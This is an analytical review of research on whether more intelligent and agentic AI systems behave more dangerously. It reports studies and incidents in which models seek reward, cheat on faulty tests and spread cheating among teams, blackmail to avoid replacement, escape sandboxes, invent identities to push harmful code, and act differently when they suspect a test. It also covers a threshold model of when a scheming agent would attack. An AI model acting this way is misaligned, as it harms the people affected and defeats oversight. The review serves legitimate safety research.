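*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tests models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which an agent could carry out a legitimate request in a dangerous way. Four models did badly at first, although their developers had already given them safety training. Training the models to act safely on such tasks helped a great deal, and then training them to be as helpful as possible removed only 16% of the improvement. A model can therefore become a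 more helpful agent without losing most of its caution, at least if it learned that caution while working as an agent.

### Training that rewards results

The models in these experiments mostly learned from examples. Training that rewards outcomes may also change what a model aims at. A program called a grader usually decides whether to give the reward. If a model learns to predict what the grader will reward, it may start working towards a high score even when its users want something else. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

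Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The test had three steps:

1. Make two copies of a saved version.
2. Train one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Train the other on documents that reverse the two preferences.
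3. Give both copies a programming task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

If a model doesn't care about the grader, believing that the grader would approve should not make it break more promises. With an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

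Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on coding style, such as which kind of loop to write, and some of these compared two authorities that were not graders. The models' sensitivity to those authorities' preferences changed relatively little during training, while their tendency to side with the grader increased. This suggests that the late version wasn't simply better at learning from documents, since that would have affected both.

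The late version also broke promises nearly as often before it read any of the documents. The documents that described a grader rewarding task completion therefore had little effect, while the others made a mostly dishonest model behave honestly for as long as it believed that honesty earned rewards.

Choosing an action for the reward it will bring is a form of goal-directedness, so this is evidence that outcome-based training can increase one part of agency and, with it, the tendency to act against what users and developers want. But the experiment did not hold intelligence fixed, because reinforcement learning was also making o3 better at solving problems, and a model needs some skill to work out what a grader will reward.

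It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a forum user called vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project on a training course, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

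Variety in training may help explain such differences. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of practice, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only about 10 rounds, but the general habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this process, in which enough variety makes this reward-seeking habit dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

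In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. If this is right, developers face a problem, because they use varied training to make agents more broadly useful.

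### The influence of other agents

The same model may also behave differently when it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each of which had to write a short program. One of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

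Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether each had been accepted. Of those that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

Yet 33% of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents did not receive it, only 4 of 68 did. The first cheating therefore came from a hint about how to get work accepted and did not require a team.

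A teammate's cheat could increase cheating in two ways. It provides working code, which raises the agent's effective capability, and the word "accepted" suggests that cheating is allowed, which raises its propensity to cheat. Experiments support both. Showing single agents a cheat without saying who wrote it raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. When the file noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

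The agents' weights never changed, so the effect depended on what they had recently read. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a fresh conversation removed most of the influence.

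Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. In the first round afterwards, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, so cheating did not always carry over to new work.

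Shared files and messaging add to agents' affordances, although having teammates is not itself a part of agency. The experiments show that a test of a single agent can badly underestimate how often the same model will break a rule in a team. We can't infer from them how often cheating starts in ordinary workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a faulty test. The effect also depended on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

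### Tests of self-preservation

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, some agents will resist replacement. The best-known test of this is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic-led study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They put models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

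Critics called the scenarios contrived because the researchers had set up a threat to the model, given it an easy means of blackmail, and left it few better ways to object. The criticism is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often agents will blackmail people at work. The tests still show that the models were sometimes willing to blackmail someone in an extreme case. The email account gave them an opportunity that a chatbot would not have had, but we can't tell from these tests whether it also made them more willing to make threats.

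The cause of this behaviour is uncertain too. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio suggests that what looks like self-preservation may come from instrumental convergence or from imitating human writing, in which people often try to survive. If imitation is the main cause, a model could make such threats without any long-term plan, because a threat is how a story like this would continue.

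### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents also did serious things that nobody had staged. The largest incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that METR discovered 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents had worked out a general way to cheat on all their problems, whereas Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had expected to find them trying to steal the answers.

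In one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old public wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. During security testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented human identities and tried to persuade real people to accept harmful code.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes smaller cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

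Bengio attributes such behaviour to how developers train the models. They first train a model to imitate human text and then apply reinforcement learning. The result is a system that searches for actions likely to achieve whatever its training rewarded, and a larger model with more training searches better. Cheating can be the easiest way to complete a task, and agents whose goals overlap have reason to cooperate. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

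Techdirt objects to saying that the agents went "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The word also wrongly suggests that the agents had abandoned their task, when the ones that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to score well on the problems OpenAI had given them. But Bengio's argument doesn't depend on the word. He says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, like saying that a plant seeks sunlight, and that using them doesn't excuse the companies. An engineer who rejects all such language would still have to explain why hundreds of agents took the same prohibited route to a high score.

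In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio calls the incidents a preview of losing control of AI. People could still stop the systems, so the incidents were not yet a loss of control in the sense used here. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The incidents are also weaker evidence about agency than the experiments, because nobody ran the same models on the same problems with less freedom. The agents had both the skill and the opportunity to do what they did, but some of the opportunity came from their skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and they found a way to communicate. A list of the tools developers provided can therefore understate what a capable agent is able to do.

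The companies responded first by restricting internet access. Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without it. These measures reduce N, the number of opportunities to harm outside systems, but do not change p. They are much easier to apply to training and testing than to finished products, because an agent that books travel or answers a company's email has to be online.

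## Whether more intelligent models behave more dangerously

To find out what intelligence contributes to risk, researchers have to change the model while keeping the tools, instructions and task the same. In the expression H = N × p × s, a smarter model could do more harm because it succeeds more often when it tries (a higher s) or because it tries more often (a higher p). There is strong evidence that newer models succeed more often, but the evidence on whether they try more or less often is mixed.

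### What more capable models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a well-defended company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with a security firm's help. The designers of earlier ranges had left a weak path for models to find, but this range had none.

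AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on this network. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of a twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. It was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

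The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. These conditions matter less for comparing the models, provided all three had the same advantages.

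Other tests also show a large improvement, though not from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

A moderate improvement in reliability at each step can sharply raise the chance of completing a long attack, because a single failure may end it. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, an attacker with a 90% chance at each step completes it about 3% of the time, since 0.9^32 ≈ 0.03. With a 99% chance at each step, the attacker completes it about 72% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step. In AISI's tests on an earlier 32-step range, Claude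 Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

These results support the premise that weak agents aren't a catastrophic threat, and they show how quickly an agent can stop being weak. They are less informative about which property of the model improved. The success rates don't show whether GPT-6 Astra understands networks better than GPT-5.6 Sol or is better at working for 40 hours without losing track of the task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

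### Whether newer models break rules more often

Anthropic has tested how often its models leave a deliberately weakened sandbox, counting the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Help Net Security.

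Mythos 5.2 was better behaved even though it was more capable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it had become better at finding security flaws. The evaluator METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, on tasks with checkable answers. Since Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, escaping presumably took little skill, and the difference between 39% and 3.1% mostly reflects how inclined the models were to escape.

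The July incident at AISI, in which an agent invented human identities, also makes Mythos 5 look unusual. AISI gave several models the same security exercise, with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs in total and found unsanctioned actions in ten. If the two counts cover the same runs, the other models took such actions in one of 79 runs, or about 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.

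OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessors, and in September AISI reported that it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than they did. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on.

A model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. Opus 5.5 rarely left the weakened sandbox, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so it may have refused fewer requests of every kind. Anthropic acknowledges that an older upgrade, Claude Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Mythos 5 could depend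 on whether the concern is an agent escaping its sandbox or a customer seeking help with a crime.

The sandbox figures count against the claim that greater intelligence always makes a model more willing to break rules. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that greater intelligence tends to have this effect but developers can more than offset it. If the weaker claim is right, p would rise if a developer made a model more intelligent without improving its safety training.

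A fall in propensity also doesn't guarantee a fall in harm. Suppose an old model takes 39% of its chances to attack a network and succeeds in 2% of its attempts, while a new one takes 3.1% of its chances and always succeeds. Over 1,000 chances, the old model causes about 8 successful attacks and the new one 31. The success rates are invented, and actual sandbox escapes are not network attacks. But when the success rate rises from almost zero to nearly 100%, as it did on Zero Energy, a twelvefold drop in propensity may not offset the increase.

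### Systematic and inconsistent errors

The rate of misbehaviour doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a goal. An agent that deletes the same backup every time is a different problem from one that occasionally deletes a random file. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into bias, which comes from the model's average behaviour being wrong, and variance, which comes from its behaviour differing between runs.

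Take two coding agents whose programs have to pass four tests. Agent A always fails the third test and passes the rest. Agent B fails each test a quarter of the time, at random. Both fail one test in four on average. If an agent fails a particular test in a fraction f of its runs, the squared bias for that test is f² and the variance is f(1 − f), which add up to f. Averaging over the four tests gives:

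| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of error from variance | 0% | 75% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last row error-incoherence. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should look like Agent A, while a merely erratic model, a "hot mess", should look like Agent B. They measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about how an AI should behave.

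The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern by itself, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though their accuracy was similar.

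The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had both lower bias and lower variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more systematic. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and its share of the error stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as a model improves. If bias fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance fell from 0.30 to 0.20, total error would halve, but variance's share would rise from 50% to 67%.

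Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently over many steps.

The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the argument from goal-directed planning applies to a less typical kind of failure, and running for longer makes an agent more erratic but no better at scheming. An erratic agent could still do great damage if it controlled a power station, but it would not systematically work around the people trying to stop it.

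The results don't fully support that conclusion. All the main tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong. They accept that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues may be an example. When o3 believed the grader wanted the task finished, the rate at which it broke its promise rose from 40% to 87%. If we treat keeping the promise as the right answer and all the runs as repeats of one task, the share of error from variance is one minus that rate, so it fell from 60% to 13%.

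Because of the same formula, the measure can miss scheming. An agent that sabotages its work in 2% of runs has an error-incoherence of 98%, even if it carefully plans each act of sabotage. Low consistency across runs therefore doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour within a run.

Zero Energy also weakens the argument that AI agents will keep failing at long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours and reached the same result in all 12 runs. This doesn't contradict the finding about errors, because there were no failed runs to divide into bias and variance. But the agent kept working toward its goal long enough to complete a difficult attack, perhaps because it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expect error correction to reduce incoherence. When they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number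 of answers. An agent can't average irreversible actions this way, but it can often check a command before running it.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They test whether one utility function could account for the choices that language models say they would make across many scenarios. They also test whether models value gambles consistently. If a model values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it should value an even chance of each at 5.

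Mazeika and colleagues find that the more capable a model is, the more consistent its stated preferences are with one another. This is the kind of consistency that the coherence theorems describe. They take the finding as evidence that models develop their own value systems, which developers didn't explicitly program, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it as it becomes more autonomous. If they are right, greater intelligence comes with one part of what makes a system goal-directed.

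One of the method's several weaknesses is that it relies on what models say, which can be a poor guide to what they do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a record of its stated preferences would not have predicted the attacks.

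Consistent answers could also come from better knowledge instead of stronger values. A capable model would rank cities by population more consistently than a weak one, but that would not show that it wants cities to grow. Similarly, a model that has learned how a thoughtful person would compare a cure for malaria with a new museum can give consistent answers without trying to bring about either. To show that the preferences guide its actions, researchers would have to give the model tools and a task, and see whether it takes opportunities to bring about the outcomes it ranked highly.

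*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Stating a preference between two outcomes is a short task, and *The Hot Mess of AI* also finds that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. Its evidence of incoherence comes from long reasoning and hard problems. A model could have stable preferences between outcomes and still act erratically when it spends a day trying to bring one about. Neither paper tests whether models with more consistent preferences also break more rules.

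### What else changes between models

Most of the comparisons above are between products, and companies change many things at once between releases. GPT-6 Astra, for example, differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than intelligence. Newer models usually have more training on agentic tasks, which can raise both skill and willingness to act even when the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better agentic performance and a risk from misalignment that was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Either the extra intelligence or the practice at acting could have caused the increase in risk.

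Safety training also differs between models, which could hide an effect of intelligence. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 both came out after the July incident, so Anthropic had a strong reason to train them not to leave their sandboxes. Also, if Mythos 5's 39% was unusually bad for its generation, almost any successor would have looked safer, regardless of its intelligence.

Newer models are also harder to assess because they more often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use.

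Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for cases in which a model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, including whether it made the model look better or worse.

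A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let u be the share of scenarios in which suspicion affects what the model does. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

r = u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₂,

where r₁ is the rate in those scenarios and r₂ is the rate in the others. Suppose that suspicion always makes the model behave perfectly, so r₁ is zero. With the sandbox result of 3.1% and u = 0.43, r₂ is about 5%, which is still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. With u = 0.96, r₂ is about 78%, and the apparent improvement could be entirely an illusion. Neither value of u comes from the sandbox test. The lower one fits the definition better, because it counts only cases in which the suspicion made a difference, but Anthropic's method could have missed some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that awareness of tests is more widespread than the company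 believes among its limitations.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and went ahead. In the original incident the targets were real. A model that believes nobody will get hurt has less reason to hold back, so r₁ could be higher than r₂. The test would then exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems sensible, since a model that too easily decides that people are simulated could hurt real ones.

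Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of the models' training or because the models recognised the test. More runs of the same tests wouldn't settle this, because every result would have the same two possible explanations.

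### What a clean experiment would vary

A cleaner experiment would start with a family of models that were pretrained on the same kind of data and differ only in size. Researchers would make four copies of each model. They would train one on agentic tasks, give another safety training, give the third both, and leave the last unchanged. With three sizes, that makes 12 models. All 12 would run in the same scaffold, with the same tools, time limits and opportunities to break a rule.

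Some of those chances would have to be easy enough for the smallest model to take. Otherwise a weak model would look well behaved only because it couldn't find a way to break the rule. Counting attempts separately from successes would also help to distinguish p from s. Running each scenario many times would show whether a model breaks the rule consistently or only occasionally.

The researchers would also need to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. They could base some scenarios closely on records of real work and make others obviously artificial, then compare the same model's behaviour in both. They could also shift the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to suspect a test, much as Boddy and Joseph propose to do with agency. This would let them estimate r₁ and r₂ instead of guessing.

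If attempts to break rules rose with model size in all four groups, intelligence alone would be raising the propensity to break them. If attempts rose only in models trained on agents' tasks, the danger would come from the combination of intelligence and agency, which the joint term γIA describes. If attempts rose only in models without safety training, developers could use that training to offset the effect of intelligence, at least up to the largest size in the experiment.

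Keeping the training the same is hard because a larger model may learn more from the same examples. Giving every model the same number of examples might leave the largest with more agentic skill and perhaps more caution. Researchers could instead train the models until all of them were equally skilled as agents, which would better isolate the effect of intelligence. Using the same number of examples is better for predicting what will happen when a company scales up its usual training.

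The Qwen3 comparison comes closest to this design, since the models share an architecture and differ mainly in size. But it measures wrong answers rather than broken rules, and the largest model has 32 billion weights, which is small for a modern system. Running the full experiment on frontier models would mean training a dozen of them, some deliberately without safety training. Researchers will probably have to use smaller models and extrapolate, which is risky because a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, as Anthropic also warns in its risk report.

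## How intelligence and agency combine, and which of them rules restrict

Even a perfect experiment on how often models try to break rules would measure only part of what a catastrophe requires, because an agent that keeps trying can't take control of much if people always stop it. Several writers therefore think that losing control of AI would take both intelligence and agency. They divide the two into different components, which affects which systems a law based on their views would cover.

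### Carlsmith's six premises

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took their four probabilities from a longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be better at everything.
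- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, and it uses that model when it plans.

AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that continues a document headed "business plan" produces a plan, but if it doesn't choose its words to advance an objective, it isn't an agentic planner. A system that can only answer questions could be an agentic planner if it chose its answers for their consequences, because the definition doesn't require any particular tools or permissions.

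Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone explains power. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. This casts doubt on the common explanation that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

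| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
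| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the second premise mainly because specialised systems might do the valuable work without anyone needing a strategically aware planner, a possibility much like Drexler's. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

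The last four probabilities multiply to about 10%. If someone now takes the first two premises for granted because companies are already building very capable agents, their total would be roughly double the original. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower overall probability. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. It is also hard to judge the later premises as if the earlier ones had already come true. A catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if a system without all three properties sought power anyway. Carlsmith mentions each of these problems and finds that low and high guesses for the premises give overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%.

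The calculation also doesn't show whether intelligence or agency matters more, because the first premise covers all three properties at once and halving any of the six probabilities halves the total.

### Removing one component

As already described, Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness would prevent most loss of control. This may seem to conflict with their claim that the risk from agents grows with their capability. A more capable agent is more likely to escape control, because escaping takes skills such as hacking and deception. It could also do more damage afterwards, for instance by designing biological weapons or controlling robots.

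The claims are compatible because the second is about systems that still have goals and ways to act. Bengio and colleagues also think that capability makes a slightly wrong goal more harmful. They recall the story, probably invented, of a factory that was given a quota for the number of nails it made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A less efficient factory would have met the quota less well and might have made some usable nails.

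Intelligence and agency are both hard to remove completely. A system in a sandbox can still influence the people who read its messages. A system allowed to act only over the internet could still do a great deal, since the head of a large organisation could do the whole job that way. Limiting intelligence to one domain, such as driving, seems more promising, although narrow systems might collude.

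The Scientist AI proposal aims both to remove goal-directedness and to restrict affordances. In theory, removing either one should be enough, but developers may not manage to remove either completely. If risk is the product of the components, reducing each of these two to a tenth of its original level would still reduce the risk to a hundredth.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates breadth from skill. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, uses the same scheme. These are some systems that lack at least one of the three:

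| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Very capable oracle | Low | High | High |

The car is highly skilled and acts without approval, yet the scheme's supporters consider the risk of losing control to it negligible. The reason may be that the car has no strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, because its model of roads and traffic contains little about money, law or the company that could recall it. Generality probably matters for loss of control largely because a general system's model also covers these things.

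Generality matters less for misuse. A system that only designed toxins would be low in both autonomy and generality, but a poisoner could still use it. Aguirre accepts that systems without all three properties are not automatically safe. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

The Singapore researchers propose work on removing each property. Developers could train systems to have minimal agency, make them unlearn hazardous subjects, or limit their skill in a given domain. Limiting skill has little downside when the task is easy, since summarising a memo doesn't require a frontier model.

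### A model with numbers

To see what it means for intelligence and agency to multiply, suppose that the risk from a system over a year is the chance that it attempts something harmful times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that agency raises only the first chance, from 0.001 to 0.1, and intelligence raises only the second, from 0.001 to 0.5.

| | Little agency | Much agency | Increase due to agency |
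|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Capable system | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0495 |

Agency multiplies the risk by 100 in both rows of the table, but the absolute increase is 500 times larger for the capable system. Someone comparing the ratios could conclude that agency matters equally at every level of intelligence, while someone comparing the absolute increases could conclude that it matters far more at high levels. The absolute increase is more relevant to policy because it determines how many more catastrophes to expect.

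Both of Bengio and colleagues' claims hold in this model. Removing agency from the capable agent eliminates 99% of the risk, and removing its intelligence eliminates 99.8%. Among highly agentic systems, greater capability multiplies the risk by 500.

Intelligence multiplies the risk by 500 and agency by 100 only because of the ranges in the example, so these factors don't show that intelligence is more important. If the weak system's chance of success were 0.01, intelligence would multiply the risk by 50 and agency would look twice as important.

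Misuse needs a term of its own, because the user supplies the intention. Suppose that the yearly chance of someone causing a similar catastrophe with the system's help is 0.0001 for a weak system and 0.06 for a capable one, whatever its agency. Adding this to the earlier figures gives:

| System | Loss of control | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oracle | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |
| Weak agent | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
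| Capable oracle | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.0605 |
| Capable agent | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The capable oracle previously had one hundredth of the capable agent's risk, and it now has more than half. Removing the agent's freedom to act eliminates only 45% of the total risk, while removing its intelligence still eliminates 99.8%.

The ranking can also reverse if different people have access to each system. If a company lets only a few vetted employees use the capable agent, the agent's misuse term is close to zero and its total is about 0.05, lower than the 0.0605 for a capable oracle open to the public.

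How much of the risk removing agency would eliminate therefore depends heavily on the size of the misuse term, which nobody knows. If it were 0.0006 for capable systems instead of 0.06, removing agency would again eliminate about 98% of the risk. Misuse is also part of why Sienicki and Sienicki reject using a single multiplication for every path to catastrophe.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

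The model assumes that intelligence has no effect on how often a system makes an attempt. But an agent that plans well should avoid attempts that will probably fail. Suppose that success is worth G to an agent with the wrong goal, and that getting caught costs it L. If s is its chance of success, it gains on average from trying only if

s × G > (1 − s) × L, which means s > L / (G + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad for the agent as success is good, it should wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. At 50%, it would make no attempts. As it became more capable, the risk it poses would stay near zero and then jump. Carlsmith likewise warns that systems with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after people start using them, because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk. A record of good behavior is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a strategically aware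 agent than for a simple one.

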